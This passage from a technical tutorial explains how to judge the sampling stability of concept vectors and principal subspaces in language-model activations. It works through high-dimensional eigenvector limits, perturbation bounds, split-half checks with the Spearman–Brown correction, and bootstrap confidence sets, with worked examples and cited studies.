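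Researchers call this change the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who discovered it for complex-valued data, according to *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026). As d/n goes to zero, the threshold also falls to zero, so every direction with excess variance becomes detectable.

The following table applies the limit to the example with different numbers of vectors.

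| Vectors | Angle of the first direction | Second direction | Third direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25° | 37° | 90° |
| 200 | 18° | 28° | 66° |
| 500 | 12° | 18° | 47° |
| 2,000 | 5.8° | 9.5° | 26° |
| 10,000 | 2.6° | 4.3° | 12° |

The third direction passes the threshold at about 111 vectors, so an analyst with 100 vectors could find a useful first direction and a rough second one, but the third would be almost entirely noise. Reducing the third direction's angle to 10 degrees takes about 14,000 vectors.

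Inserting a sample eigenvalue directly into the formula underestimates the angle. For the third direction, using 4.67 instead of 4 gives 23 degrees instead of 26. Donoho and colleagues provide the inverse of the eigenvalue formula, which converts 4.67 back to 4. This corrects the eigenvalue but cannot correct the direction, and it assumes that all the background directions have the same known variance.

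Real activations do not have such a flat background. *The Asymptotic Properties of the Extreme Eigenvectors* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the limit to backgrounds with unequal variances. Its condition for detection amounts to requiring that γ times the average of (t/(λ − t))² over the background variances t be less than 1. Variances just below λ dominate this average. If a tenth of the background directions in the example had a variance of 3 instead of 1, the condition would still hold for the third direction, but its angle would double from 26 to 52 degrees. A steadily declining spectrum, like the one Subedi and colleagues measured in BERT, would have many background directions with variances close to the cut.

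Pu and colleagues also need unequal concept eigenvalues to differ by a fixed proportion. The limits in this section therefore estimate the typical error for a known population spectrum, whereas the Davis–Kahan theorem gives a guaranteed bound for any spectrum with a gap.

### Bounds based on relative gaps

Several recent theorems keep the form of a guarantee but use more information about the noise. Jirak and Wahl rescale the noise before measuring it. For the k leading directions, their method divides each entry Eⱼᵢ by two square roots, one for each direction. For a kept direction i, this is the square root of λᵢ − λₖ₊₁, its distance from the first dropped eigenvalue. For a dropped direction, it is the square root of the eigengap. The operator norm of the rescaled noise, δ, replaces the ratio of ‖E‖ to the gap, and

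‖P̂ − P‖F ≤ 4√2 √k δ

if k is at most half the number of dimensions. The rescaling reduces the large noise along leading directions that are far above the cut.

In the three-direction example, δ is about 0.67, an improvement on ‖E‖ divided by the gap, which is about 1.7. But the bound's constant is large, so the bound comes to 6.5, well above the greatest possible distance of √6 ≈ 2.4. It becomes informative at about 11,000 vectors.

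This inequality holds for any perturbation, Gaussian or not. To use it, an analyst needs to know the eigenvalues near the cut and bound the rescaled noise. Jirak and Wahl bound this noise for independent vectors with enough finite moments, a weaker requirement than sub-Gaussian tails.

### Tran and Vu's two terms

Tran and Vu separate the overall strength of the noise from its interaction with the leading eigenvectors. For a covariance matrix, their bound on the sine of the largest angle is

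24 [ (‖E‖/λₖ) log(6λ₁/(λₖ − λₖ₊₁)) + r²x/(λₖ − λₖ₊₁) ].

Here r counts the eigenvalues down to half of λₖ, and x is the largest noise entry, in absolute value, between any two of the corresponding r eigenvectors. The first term divides the noise by the eigenvalue instead of the gap. The second term still divides by the gap, but has x in place of ‖E‖.

The difference can be very large. In a symmetric N×N noise matrix whose entries are independent with variance 1, ‖E‖ is close to 2√N, while the noise entry between two fixed directions is at most on the order of log N. Tran and Vu believe both terms are necessary and the bound is optimal up to the logarithm. They attribute the first term to the detection threshold, since no bound can guarantee a small angle when the noise is stronger than the signal.

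The theorem requires the gap to be at least 4‖E‖ and at most λₖ/4. It is meant for cuts between two large eigenvalues that are fairly close to each other, and Tran and Vu note that the classical bound is better for larger gaps. The three-direction example meets neither condition, because its gap of 3 is less than 4‖E‖ ≈ 21 and more than λₖ/4 = 1. Collecting about 95,000 vectors would reduce ‖E‖ enough to meet the lower limit, but the gap would still exceed the upper limit, and the actual error would be only about 4 degrees.

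This theorem also helps less with covariance noise than with noise whose entries are independent, because covariance noise depends on the signal and is strongest along the leading eigenvectors. In the example, the sampling error in the variance of the first direction alone is typically 1.6, or about 30% of ‖E‖. Multiplying it by r² = 9 gives a second numerator of 14, well above ‖E‖.

### Random-noise versions of Wedin's theorem

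Concept vectors with independent noise come closer to this case. O'Rourke, Vu and Wang proved an improved bound for low-rank matrices with random noise, which Bhardwaj and Vu (2023), in *Matrix Perturbation*, restate for the leading singular vector. Up to a constant, and for a fixed rank, its error is at most the sum of

K/gap, ‖E‖/σ₁ and ‖E‖²/(gap × σ₁),

where K limits the size of any single noise entry. The gap can now be smaller than ‖E‖, as long as its product with the singular value is much larger than ‖E‖². Bhardwaj and Vu give the example of an N×N matrix of fixed rank whose entries are of order 1, with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The classical theorem needs a gap larger than √N, whereas a gap larger than √(log N) is enough for the improved one.

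Wang extends this approach to whole subspaces of rectangular matrices. For a d×m matrix of rank r with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1, the sine of the largest angle is at most a constant times

√k √(r + log(d + m)) / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁) + ‖E‖/σₖ.

The first term covers mixing with the signal directions that the analyst dropped. Its numerator is small because it involves only a few noise entries. If the analyst keeps all r signal directions, this term is zero. The second term covers mixing with the pure-noise directions. There are many more of these, and their singular values would be zero without noise, so their distance from the k-th singular value is σₖ.

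Suppose the stacked-vector example, with 4,096 coordinates and 20 concepts, had singular values of 2,000, 1,100 and 1,000, and the analyst kept two directions. The gap is 100 and ‖E‖ is 68.5, so the version of Wedin's theorem that subtracts ‖E‖ from the gap bounds the sine of the angle by about 2. Wang's theorem for general noise, which has modest explicit constants, gives about 0.5, or 30 degrees. The actual angle on the activation side is about 3 degrees.

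These results require the signal matrix to have low rank, which is at best approximately true of real concept vectors. Wang's Gaussian theorem also requires the gap to exceed a constant times r√(r + log(d + m)). The version with fully explicit constants is impractical because it requires singular values above 150,000 for a matrix of this size and rank. Wang did not try to optimize the constants, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the error scales than for providing numerical guarantees.

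An analyst can also apply such bounds to the three-direction example by treating the 2,000×1,000 data matrix as a signal of rank 3 plus Gaussian noise. The noise norm is then about 76, and the third observed singular value is about 97. The more favorable mixed-gap version of Wedin's theorem limits the angle to about 52 degrees, which is at least informative, unlike the covariance bound. More data would lower this bound, but never below 30 degrees, because both the noise norm and the singular values grow with √n. The actual error in the estimated directions still goes to zero. The bound doesn't, because Wedin's theorem covers both sides of the matrix, and the error in the weights of individual texts does not disappear as the number of texts grows.

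### Cuts through a cluster of near-equal eigenvalues

All of these results require some gap at the cut. Suppose the concept in the three-direction example had a fourth direction, the third and fourth had variances of 4.1 and 3.9, and the analyst still kept three. The population subspace would be well defined, but estimating it would require distinguishing two nearly equal variances from a sample.

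The two-dimensional picture used earlier for the sin 2Θ theorem shows how often this fails. The population covariance of the two directions corresponds to a point whose distance from the origin is half the gap, or 0.1. With 2,000 vectors, sampling noise moves that point by about 0.09 in each coordinate. In about 13% of samples, the point ends up on the opposite side of the origin, and the third estimated direction is then closer to the fourth true direction than to the third. In most other samples, the third estimated direction is a mixture of the two. Two samples from the same source can therefore yield substantially different three-dimensional subspaces.

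Reducing the typical mixing angle to 6 degrees would take about 40,000 vectors. Moving the cut is much easier. If the analyst keeps both directions, the mixing between them no longer matters, and each is off by about 26 degrees, like the third direction in the original example. Dropping both leaves only the first two directions, which are more accurate.

When eigenvalues are exactly tied, more data cannot help separate their directions. If m directions have equal eigenvalues and the cut keeps s of them, each sample gives an essentially random s-dimensional subspace of the space spanned by all m. For two independent samples, the average squared cosine between these subspaces is s/m, even if both samples determine the full m-dimensional space perfectly. That full space can still be estimated. *Limiting Laws for Divergent Spiked Eigenvalues and Largest Non-spiked Eigenvalue* (2017) proves that,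 for eigenvalues that grow without limit, the angle between each true direction in a tied group and the span of the estimated group goes to zero.

Climate scientists have long had a rule of thumb for such clusters. They use principal components, which they call empirical orthogonal functions, to find recurring patterns in fields such as air pressure. In 1982, North, Bell, Cahalan and Moeng estimated the sampling error of an eigenvalue as

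λ√(2/n),

where n is the number of independent observations. Quadrelli, Bretherton and Wallace (2005), in *On Sampling Errors in Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, explain that eigenvalues with overlapping error ranges form an "effective multiplet", and that an analyst should avoid cutting the list inside one. Gille, in *Details and Variations on Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, similarly advises students to treat two patterns with nearly equal variances as a coupled pair. The patterns may still be meaningful together.

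Quadrelli and colleagues also calculated the eigenvector error that goes with the rule. The typical mixing angle between directions i and j, in radians, is √(λᵢλⱼ/n)/(λᵢ − λⱼ), the square root of one term in the first-order formula. When the error ranges of two eigenvalues just touch, the angle is about 20 degrees. In their winter sea-level pressure data, with about 150 effectively independent months, the first two patterns mixed by about 8 degrees. The leading pattern at an altitude of about 5 kilometers was less distinct, and estimating it equally well would have required about 450 months.

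The rule of thumb is too lenient for activations with thousands of dimensions. In the original three-direction example, the error ranges are 4 ± 0.13 and 1 ± 0.03, so the third eigenvalue passes easily. The rule applies to one pair at a time, and the third direction mixes with any given dropped direction by less than 1 degree. Together, though, the 997 dropped directions turn it by 26 degrees. Separate error ranges therefore don't show that the kept directions are accurate, although overlapping ones are a good reason to move a cut.

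The second and third components of Gemma's emotion vectors fail even the lenient test. If the 171 emotions were a random sample from a larger set, these components' shares of variance would be 13.4% ± 1.4 and 11.6% ± 1.3. The ranges overlap, so an analyst should keep both components or neither. Applied this way, the rule measures how much the components depend on the choice of emotions. It doesn't measure the error from averaging a finite number of stories per emotion, which more stories would reduce.

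## Split-half estimates of subspace stability

Formulas for the typical error require the population eigenvalues, which are unknown for real activations. Split-half agreement doesn't require them. The analyst divides the data into two disjoint halves, estimates the subspace from each, and measures how similar the two estimates are. The three-direction example has 2,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, so each half would have 1,000 vectors.

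### How to run the check

1. Divide the texts at random into two halves. Keep anything that shares variation on the same side, such as the tokens of one text, the prompts from one template, or the two members of a matched pair.
2. Run the whole estimation separately in each half, including any centering and any removal of unwanted directions.
3. Compute the principal angles between the two estimated subspaces.
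4. Repeat this for many random splits, and report the median and range of each angle.

Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, used this approach for a single direction, the difference between a model's average activations for pleased and annoyed messages. They had 100 message pairs per language on 25 topics and kept the four pairs on each topic together. They chose a layer using ten topics and measured agreement on the other fifteen, over 100 random splits into seven and eight topics. Choosing the layer on the same fifteen topics would have inflated the result, because they would have tended to pick a layer where the halves happened to agree.

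Repeating the split makes the result less dependent on any one division, but it doesn't add data. For Yoruba messages in the smallest Gemma 4 model tested, the average cosine over the 100 splits was 0.10, with a confidence interval of −0.10 to 0.30 based on leaving out one topic at a time.

Every text that affects the estimate, including the baseline texts, has to go into one half or the other. If an analyst splits the concept texts but subtracts the same baseline average in both halves, both vectors contain the baseline's sampling error. With equal numbers of concept and baseline texts, the vectors would then have a cosine of about 0.33 even if the model's activations didn't differ between the two kinds of text and both vectors were pure noise.

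Comparing a subset with the full sample causes a similar problem. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) computed steering vectors for 36 behaviors of Llama 2-7B-Chat. Researchers add these vectors to a model's activations to change its behavior. On most datasets, a vector from 150 pairs of activations had a cosine above 0.95 with a reference vector from 500 pairs. But the 150 pairs were among the 500, so the two vectors shared some of their noise. Under a simple model with independent noise, a cosine of 0.95 between the subset and reference vectors corresponds to about 0.86 between vectors from two disjoint sets of 150 pairs. Even without any signal, the subset and reference vectors would have a cosine of about 0.55.

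In the three-direction example, the high-dimensional limit gives angles of about 12, 19 and 48 degrees between the halves. Reporting only their average cosine, 0.86, would hide the 48-degree angle, so the analyst should report each angle.

It also helps to compare split-half angles with those expected by chance. *Multi-faceted Neuroimaging Data Integration via Analysis of Subspaces* (2024) notes that angles between similar subspaces can seem large in high dimensions, and compares the observed angles with those between a fixed subspace and random directions. In 1,000 dimensions, 95% of random directions are more than 85 degrees from a given three-dimensional subspace. An angle of 48 degrees is therefore strong evidence of a shared direction, even though the estimate of that direction from each half is imprecise.

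### Why the halves disagree more than the full estimate errs

The angle between the estimates from the two halves overstates the error of the full estimate because both estimates are noisy, whereas the population direction is not, and because each uses only half of the data.

For a single direction u, suppose each half's estimate is at an angle θ from u. The two estimates can then be written as

cos θ · u + sin θ · x  and  cos θ · u + sin θ · y,

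where x and y are unit vectors perpendicular to u. If the errors are independent and spread over many dimensions, x and y are nearly perpendicular to each other. The cosine between the estimates is then about cos²θ, the squared cosine of each with the truth.

For small angles, the angle between the two half-sample estimates is about √2 times the error of either one. Each half-sample estimate has about √2 times the error of the full estimate because it uses half the data, so the angle between the halves is about twice the full estimate's error. In the three-direction example, the full estimates are off by 5.8, 9.5 and 26 degrees, roughly half of the 12, 19 and 48 degrees between the halves.

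*On the overlaps between eigenvectors of correlated random matrices* (2016) derives formulas for the expected overlap between eigenvectors from two independent samples of the same high-dimensional population. It also proposes using these formulas to test whether two samples, such as measurements from separate time intervals, come from the same population matrix.

The two halves also give an estimate of ‖E‖. If E₁ and E₂ are the errors of the two half-sample covariances, the error of the full covariance is E = (E₁ + E₂)/2. This sum can't be observed, but E₁ − E₂ can, because it equals the difference between the two half-sample covariances. Since the errors are independent and have mean zero, half of this difference is typically about as large as E. Rajput uses the norm of the whole difference as one of two noise estimates, so that estimate is about twice the typical noise.

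### The Spearman–Brown step-up

For a difference of means, a simple formula converts the agreement between halves into the accuracy of the full estimate. Let the true difference have length s, and let each pair of texts contribute independent noise with a total variance of N over all coordinates. With n pairs, the noise in the estimated vector has a squared length of about N/n and is nearly perpendicular to the true difference. The squared cosine between the estimate and the truth is therefore

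s² / (s² + N/n).

Each half has n/2 pairs, so its noise has a squared length of 2N/n. The inner product of the two half-sample vectors is about s², because their errors are nearly perpendicular, and the cosine between them is

ρ = s² / (s² + 2N/n).

Solving this for N/n gives s²(1 − ρ)/(2ρ), and inserting that into the first expression gives

2ρ / (1 + ρ).

Charles Spearman and William Brown each published this correction in 1910, in the same issue of the *British Journal of Psychology*. The correction gives the squared cosine between the full estimate and the truth, so the cosine is its square root. For halves that agree at 0.67, the corrected value is 0.80, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.89 and an angle of 27 degrees. The 0.80 is also the expected cosine between the full estimate and one from a new sample of the same size.

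Neuroscientists use the formula to calculate the best that any model could do at predicting noisy brain recordings. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) analyze a version that averages the corrected values over many splits. Its results are too high when the signal is weak and the recording is short, because random error makes some estimates negative, and the method sets these to zero but keeps the estimates that are too high. Analysts who measure weak concept directions can avoid this bias by keeping negative cosines when they average over splits.

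### Applying the step-up to principal components

The derivation does not cover principal components, because an eigenvector is not an average over texts. The limit formula for the three-direction example lets us check whether the step-up still works for them. The table also includes two hypothetical cases in which the third direction's variance is 2.5 or 2 instead of 4.

| Population variance | Cosine between halves | Step-up | Squared cosine of the full estimate with the truth |
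|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 2.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The step-up is accurate for all three directions of the original example, including the trailing one. It overestimates the error as the variance approaches the detection threshold, and it fails completely at a variance of 2. At that variance, the estimates from the two halves have no overlap in the limit, although the full estimate is 55 degrees from the true direction, much closer than chance.

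The tangents show why. Let γ again be the number of dimensions divided by the number of vectors, and ℓ the variance λ of the direction minus the background variance of 1. The full estimate has tan²θ = γλ/(ℓ² − γ), and each half has 2γ in place of γ. The step-up divides a half's tan²θ by two, which gives

γλ / (ℓ² − 2γ).

This corrects the numerator but leaves 2γ in the denominator, where the full sample has γ. The difference hardly matters if ℓ² is much larger than γ. If ℓ² is between γ and 2γ, the direction is detectable in the full sample but not in either half. In the example, this happens for variances between about 1.71 and 2.

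Real halves would probably agree slightly even with a variance of 2, because the threshold is sharp only in the limit. According to *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009), with a fixed number of dimensions and vectors, the leading sample direction only becomes increasingly likely to lose its relation to the true one. An agreement near zero shows that the halves are too small to confirm the direction. The full estimate may still be useful, but the analyst needs more texts to find out.

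### Agreement among 1,036 concept vectors

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) is probably the largest split-half study of concept vectors so far. It covers 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts relevant to AI safety and alignment, such as admitting and hiding an error. Two language models wrote a total of 1,000 stories for each side of every pair, in five languages and ten genres. Each story for one side had a counterpart for the other with the same premise. The vector for a pair is the difference between the average activations for its two sides, leaving out the first 50 tokens of each story.

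They used AUROC to measure how well these vectors classify new stories. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen story from one pole scores higher than one from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ranges in the next table cover the medians for Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b. The last column uses the noise model behind the step-up, fitted to the agreement at 8 stories.

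| Stories per pole | AUROC | Cosine between independent vectors | Prediction of the noise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 | (fitted) |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500 | not reported | 0.994–0.995 | about 0.98 |

In this model, the cosine between two vectors, each estimated from n stories per pole, is 1/(1 + c/n), and the agreement at 8 stories implies that c is between 9 and 12.5. With c in that range, the model correctly predicts the agreement at 128 stories, but at 500 stories, the size of each half of the full set, it predicts three to five times as much noise as Scherbakov and colleagues found.

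For the figures at 8 and 128 stories, Scherbakov and colleagues sampled the two poles independently, but for the halves they kept stories with the same premise together. Matching stories this way can reduce noise, but they do not report matched samples of 128 stories or unmatched samples of 500, so it is unclear how much of the discrepancy the matching explains.

The step-up works within the matched data. Vectors from 250 stories per pole agreed at 0.988 to 0.990. From this, the step-up predicts agreement of 0.994 to 0.995 for 500 stories per pole, which is the same as the measured range.

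Some concepts needed more stories than others. All five pairs about leadership styles were in the fastest-converging third in every model, while all six about honor and shame were in the slowest third. Vectors converged more slowly when the two poles used similar words, perhaps because the true difference between their averages was smaller. The ranking of concepts by agreement was nearly the same in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.96.

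### Why an unstable direction can still classify well

With 8 stories per pole, two independent vectors were typically 62 to 67 degrees apart, yet each could classify new stories fairly well. The squared-cosine rule implies that each vector was about 47 to 51 degrees from the direction that unlimited stories would give. Projecting onto either vector therefore kept 62% to 69% of the distance between the two poles' averages.

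Suppose the scores of both poles are Gaussian, with means three standard deviations apart along the true direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.98. Along an estimated direction with a cosine of 0.65 to the true one and the same spread, the means are 1.95 standard deviations apart, and the AUROC is still 0.92. Two such estimates can therefore both classify well even if their errors point in entirely different directions.

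Said and colleagues found the same pattern with sentiment. For each language and model, they trained a logistic regression classifier on the ten selection topics and tested it on the other fifteen. In the Gemma model where the Yoruba directions had an agreement of 0.10, the Yoruba classifier was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the same model, the English directions had an agreement of 0.85, and the English classifier was right 98% of the time.

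A classifier's weight vector can be even less reproducible than a difference of means. When Said and colleagues trained a classifier on each half of the English data for this model, the two weight vectors had a cosine of 0.52, compared with 0.86 for the mean differences. The mean difference was more stable in all 23 combinations of model, language and method that they could compare. They had chosen the layers by how stable the mean difference was, though, which may have favored it.

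High accuracy on new texts is thus weak evidence that a direction is precise enough to compare with another one. But accuracy in a small pilot can indicate which concepts will probably need the most data. In the study by Scherbakov and colleagues, the AUROC of an 8-story vector had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.82 with the agreement between 250-story vectors.

### Comparing two concepts across halves

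Sampling noise also keeps the cosine between two concepts' estimated vectors below 1, even if the concepts have the same population direction. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) therefore compares the cosine between two directions with the split-half agreement of each. The step-up corrects the raw agreement between halves, which is lower than the cosine between two full-sample estimates of the same direction would be because each half contains less data.

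Shared noise can instead make two estimates look too similar. Said and colleagues translated Hausa and Yoruba messages into English and back, then compared the sentiment directions from the original and translated texts. They calculated the cosine that two noisy estimates of the same direction would have if their errors were independent. The observed cosine was higher in all 15 comparisons. For Hausa in one model, it was 0.93, compared with a calculated value of 0.86. The two directions probably shared much of their sampling error because the translated messages came from the original ones.

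Scherbakov and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting each concept's stories into two sets of 500 per pole and comparing one concept's vector from one half with another concept's vector from the other half. In Qwen3-8B, the nearest neighbors of warmth versus coldness included empathy versus indifference, with a cosine of 0.94, or a sine of 0.33. The estimation noise for a typical concept, corrected for the full set of stories, has a sine of about 0.07 to 0.08, so the separation is more than four times the noise. In all three models, every concept was separated from its nearest neighbor by more than 2.4 times the noise.

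This is good evidence that nearby concepts have different directions in this set of stories. The same crossing of halves also works for comparing layers.

### Biases that both halves share

Random halves contain the same mixture of templates, authors and genres, so an error that affects both equally doesn't lower their agreement. Maier and colleagues note that noise correlated between recordings inflates the estimated ceiling in the same way, because the calculation counts the shared noise as signal.

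In the data of Scherbakov and colleagues, concept vectors differed more between story generators than between random halves. Each of the two generators wrote 500 stories per pole, so splitting by generator gives sets of the same size as the random halves. Vectors from the random halves had a cosine similarity of 0.994 to 0.995, an angle of about 6 degrees. Vectors from the two generators had a cosine similarity of only 0.87, an angle of about 30 degrees. Even so, a vector from one generator's stories classified the other's stories with an AUROC of at least 0.993.

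Changing the generator thus rotated a typical concept vector by more than the 19 degrees between warmth and empathy. These two vectors might rotate together and remain distinct, but the ratio of 2.4 does not show whether they do, because it accounts only for random variation between stories.

An analyst can look for such biases by splitting the data by the suspected cause. When Scherbakov and colleagues compared vectors from one genre with vectors from the other nine, the median cosine was about 0.92. It was about 0.95 when they compared one language with the other four. The noise measured in the random halves would lower the cosines only to roughly 0.985 and 0.99, even after accounting for the smaller number of stories in these comparisons.

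Prompt templates can matter even more. With some of Braun's templates, which instructed the model to show or avoid a behavior, vectors from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the 500-pair reference on most datasets. If the vectors were pure noise, the overlap between the samples would give a cosine of only 0.14. Adding five worked examples to the instruction produced vectors that were equally stable, but their cosine with the vectors from the instruction alone was at most 0.44. Across all seven templates, cosines between vectors for the same behavior ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, although the vectors changed the model's behavior by similar amounts on average.

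Scherbakov and colleagues also measured how much each concept's vector rotated when they placed the same stories in different prompt formats. This rotation was almost uncorrelated with how quickly the vector converged, so high agreement between halves does not suggest that a vector will be robust to such changes.

Split-half agreement can also be high when the estimated direction tracks the wrong property. In one layer of AfroLlama, a model adapted to African languages, Said and colleagues found an agreement of 0.94 for the Yoruba sentiment direction. That direction had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with a direction that separated long messages from short ones. They excluded layers where this overlap was 0.15 or higher, which left no usable layer for that combination of model, language and method. Such a filter can only detect overlap with properties that the analyst measures.

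## Bootstrap estimates of subspace stability

Splitting the data shows how well two half-size estimates agree, but researchers usually want the error of the estimate from all their texts. The bootstrap simulates new full-size samples by drawing from those texts with replacement. Fisher, Caffo and colleagues (2014), in *Fast, Exact Bootstrap Principal Component Analysis for p > 1 million*, trace its use for principal components to a 1983 proposal by Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron.

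### Resampling texts with replacement

1. From the n texts, draw n with replacement. Some texts will appear several times, and about 37% will not appear at all.
2. Rerun the whole estimation on the drawn texts, including any centering and any data-driven choice of the number of directions.
3. Compute the principal angles between the new subspace and the one from the full sample.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times or more, and report the median and a high percentile of each angle.

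The full-sample estimate stands in for the unknown population subspace, and the resampled estimates stand in for estimates from new samples. If the substitution works, the angles from step 3 have about the same distribution as the angle between the full-sample estimate and the population subspace.

The analyst has to resample whole texts, or whole templates if the prompts come from templates, because tokens from the same text are correlated. In the earlier example of 2,000 tokens from 20 texts, resampling individual tokens would understate the noise about fivefold. For concept vectors, the analyst resamples texts separately within each concept. If all concepts share a baseline, the analyst resamples the baseline texts once per round and uses that sample for every concept, so that the shared error appears in every column as it does in the real data.

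An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so a resampled eigenvector can come out reversed, and averaging it with the others would make a stable direction look unstable. The analyst can flip each resampled eigenvector whose inner product with the original is negative. Two components with similar variances can also swap order between resamples, so they need to be matched to the original components. Principal angles need neither correction because they depend only on the subspace.

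The inner products between the resampled and original components are still useful, and Fisher and colleagues use them to describe rotation among the leading components. If the second and third components mix heavily but the principal angles stay small, the subspace is stable and only its individual axes are unstable.

Fisher and colleagues also made the procedure much faster. Every resampled observation lies in the span of the original ones, so they compute one singular value decomposition and then resample each observation's coordinates within that span. For 352 brain scans with about 3 million measurements each, 1,000 resamples took 47 minutes on a laptop, compared with an estimated four days for the standard method.

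When there are fewer texts than dimensions, every bootstrap estimate lies in the span of the sample, even if the population direction lies mostly outside it, so the bootstrap can miss much of the error. Fisher and colleagues argue that the variation outside the span is usually small when a few directions dominate the population. This argument is weaker for a trailing direction, whose error can come from hundreds of weak directions.

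### The weighted bootstrap and its confidence set

In the ordinary bootstrap, the number of times a text appears is a random weight with mean 1 and a variance very close to 1. Naumov, Spokoiny and Ulyanov (2017), in *Bootstrap Confidence Sets for Spectral Projectors of Sample Covariance*, replace these counts with independent random weights:

1. Compute the sample covariance M and the projector P̂ onto the eigenvectors of interest.
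2. Draw independent weights w₁, …, wₙ with mean 1 and variance 1, for example from a Gaussian distribution.
3. Compute the reweighted covariance M° = (1/n) (w₁x₁x₁ᵀ + … + wₙxₙxₙᵀ) and the projector P° onto its eigenvectors of the same rank in the ordering.
4. Record n‖P° − P̂‖F².
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times, and find the value q that only a fraction α of the results exceed.
6. Take as the confidence set all projectors P with n‖P − P̂‖F² ≤ q.

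With α = 0.05, the set should contain the population projector for about 95% of samples. Since the squared Frobenius distance is twice the sum of the squared sines of the principal angles, the set consists of all subspaces for which the squared sines of the angles with the estimate add up to at most q/(2n).

The weighted bootstrap does not need the population eigenvalues or a normal approximation to the distance. Naumov and colleagues warn that this approximation can require "astronomic" sample sizes. An earlier method by Koltchinskii and Lounici splits the sample into three parts to estimate the unknown quantities, whereas the weighted bootstrap uses all the data at once.

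The theorem that justifies the method assumes Gaussian data and Gaussian weights, and it covers the eigenvectors of one eigenvalue, which may be repeated. It bounds the difference between α and the actual probability that the set misses the population projector. For a single eigenvector, one term of the bound is a constant times

(trace³ / (gap³ × g)) (√(log³n / n) + √(log³p / n)),

where p is the number of dimensions and the gap is the distance to the nearest other eigenvalue. To get g, compute 2λᵢλⱼ/(λᵢ − λⱼ)² for the chosen eigenvalue λᵢ and every other eigenvalue λⱼ, and take the geometric mean of the two largest results. As the gap shrinks, g grows and partly offsets the cubed gap. The term still grows with the inverse square of the gap if there is one close neighbor, and with its inverse if there are many equally close ones.

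In the three-direction example, this term is about 61,000 for the first direction and 45 million for the third, before multiplying by the unknown constant. A difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the theorem gives no useful bound for either direction.

Simulations by Naumov and colleagues show that the method can work well where the theorem gives no useful guarantee. One simulation used 500 dimensions, with leading eigenvalues of 36, 30, 25 and 19 and the rest between 1 and 5. Across 50 datasets, the sets with nominal 95% coverage had a median coverage of the leading projector of 97.7% with 100 vectors and 95.1% with 3,000. Coverage varied between datasets. In a 100-dimensional case, its interquartile range was 9 percentage points with 100 vectors and 2 with 3,000.

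In another simulation, the two largest eigenvalues were tied and the projector included both eigenvectors. With 3,000 vectors, coverage was again 95%, so the tie between the kept directions did not reduce coverage. However, all three simulations tested only the projector for the largest eigenvalue, not trailing directions.

### Weaker assumptions about the data

Jirak and Wahl prove similar results without assuming Gaussian data. Their version multiplies each activation by a random number whose square has mean 1. These squares are the weights in the covariance, so the weights are never negative, whereas about one in six of the Gaussian weights in the original method is. Jirak and Wahl then rescale the squared distances by the variance of these weights.

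Their theorems cover blocks of neighboring eigenvalues, including the k largest, so they apply to whole concept subspaces. The data must still be independent, and each coordinate must have enough finite moments (more than 12 in the sharper of the two bootstrap theorems). That theorem also requires a product of several coordinates to average to zero whenever one of them appears only once, as it would if the coordinates were independent.

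Using relative gaps also extends the method to lower-ranked directions. If each eigenvalue is about 37% of the one before it, the bound of Naumov and colleagues becomes trivial for the J-th direction once J exceeds log(n)/6, which with 2,000 vectors means from the second direction on. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound of Jirak and Wahl remains useful until J approaches n^(1/6), or about 3.5 for the same number of vectors.

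However, their theorems do not apply to the three-direction example. The theorems require a measure of noise relative to the gaps to be below a small constant, and for the three-dimensional subspace this measure is about 5. It is this large mostly because the total variance of the 997 weak directions is more than 300 times the gap.

### Failure in high dimensions

El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions*, tested the ordinary bootstrap on the largest sample eigenvalue. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 observations each and resampled every dataset 999 times. All population eigenvalues were 1 except the largest, which they varied.

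When all population eigenvalues were 1 and the data were Gaussian, the bootstrap overstated the variance of the top sample eigenvalue by a factor of about 4 at p/n = 0.1 and up to 60 at p/n = 0.5. This error shrank only gradually as the largest population eigenvalue separated from the rest. At p/n = 0.5, the bootstrap still overstated the variance by a factor of 2.2 when that eigenvalue was 3.1, well above the detection threshold of 1.71. The estimates became accurate only for large, well-separated eigenvalues.

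The bootstrap was no better at assessing the gap between the first two sample eigenvalues, which an analyst might use to decide how many components to keep. It overstated the variance of this gap and understated the size of its bias. For data with heavier tails, the results also varied erratically from one dataset to the next.

El Karoui and Purdom attribute the failure to how reweighting changes the data. Giving a text weight w is the same as multiplying its activation vector by √w, so reweighting turns a Gaussian sample into a mixture of vectors with very different lengths. This has little effect in low dimensions, but in high dimensions it changes the whole spectrum.

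Collecting more data does not help if the number of dimensions grows in proportion. Dette and Rohde (2024), in *Computationally Tractable Nonparametric Bootstrap of High-Dimensional Sample Covariance Matrices*, simulated 80,000 vectors in 40,000 dimensions, and the eigenvalues of an ordinary bootstrap sample still had a clearly different distribution from those of the original sample. They propose drawing fewer vectors and proportionally fewer coordinates. This reproduces averages over the whole spectrum, but it is unsuitable for measuring subspace stability because dropping coordinates also removes parts of the concept directions.

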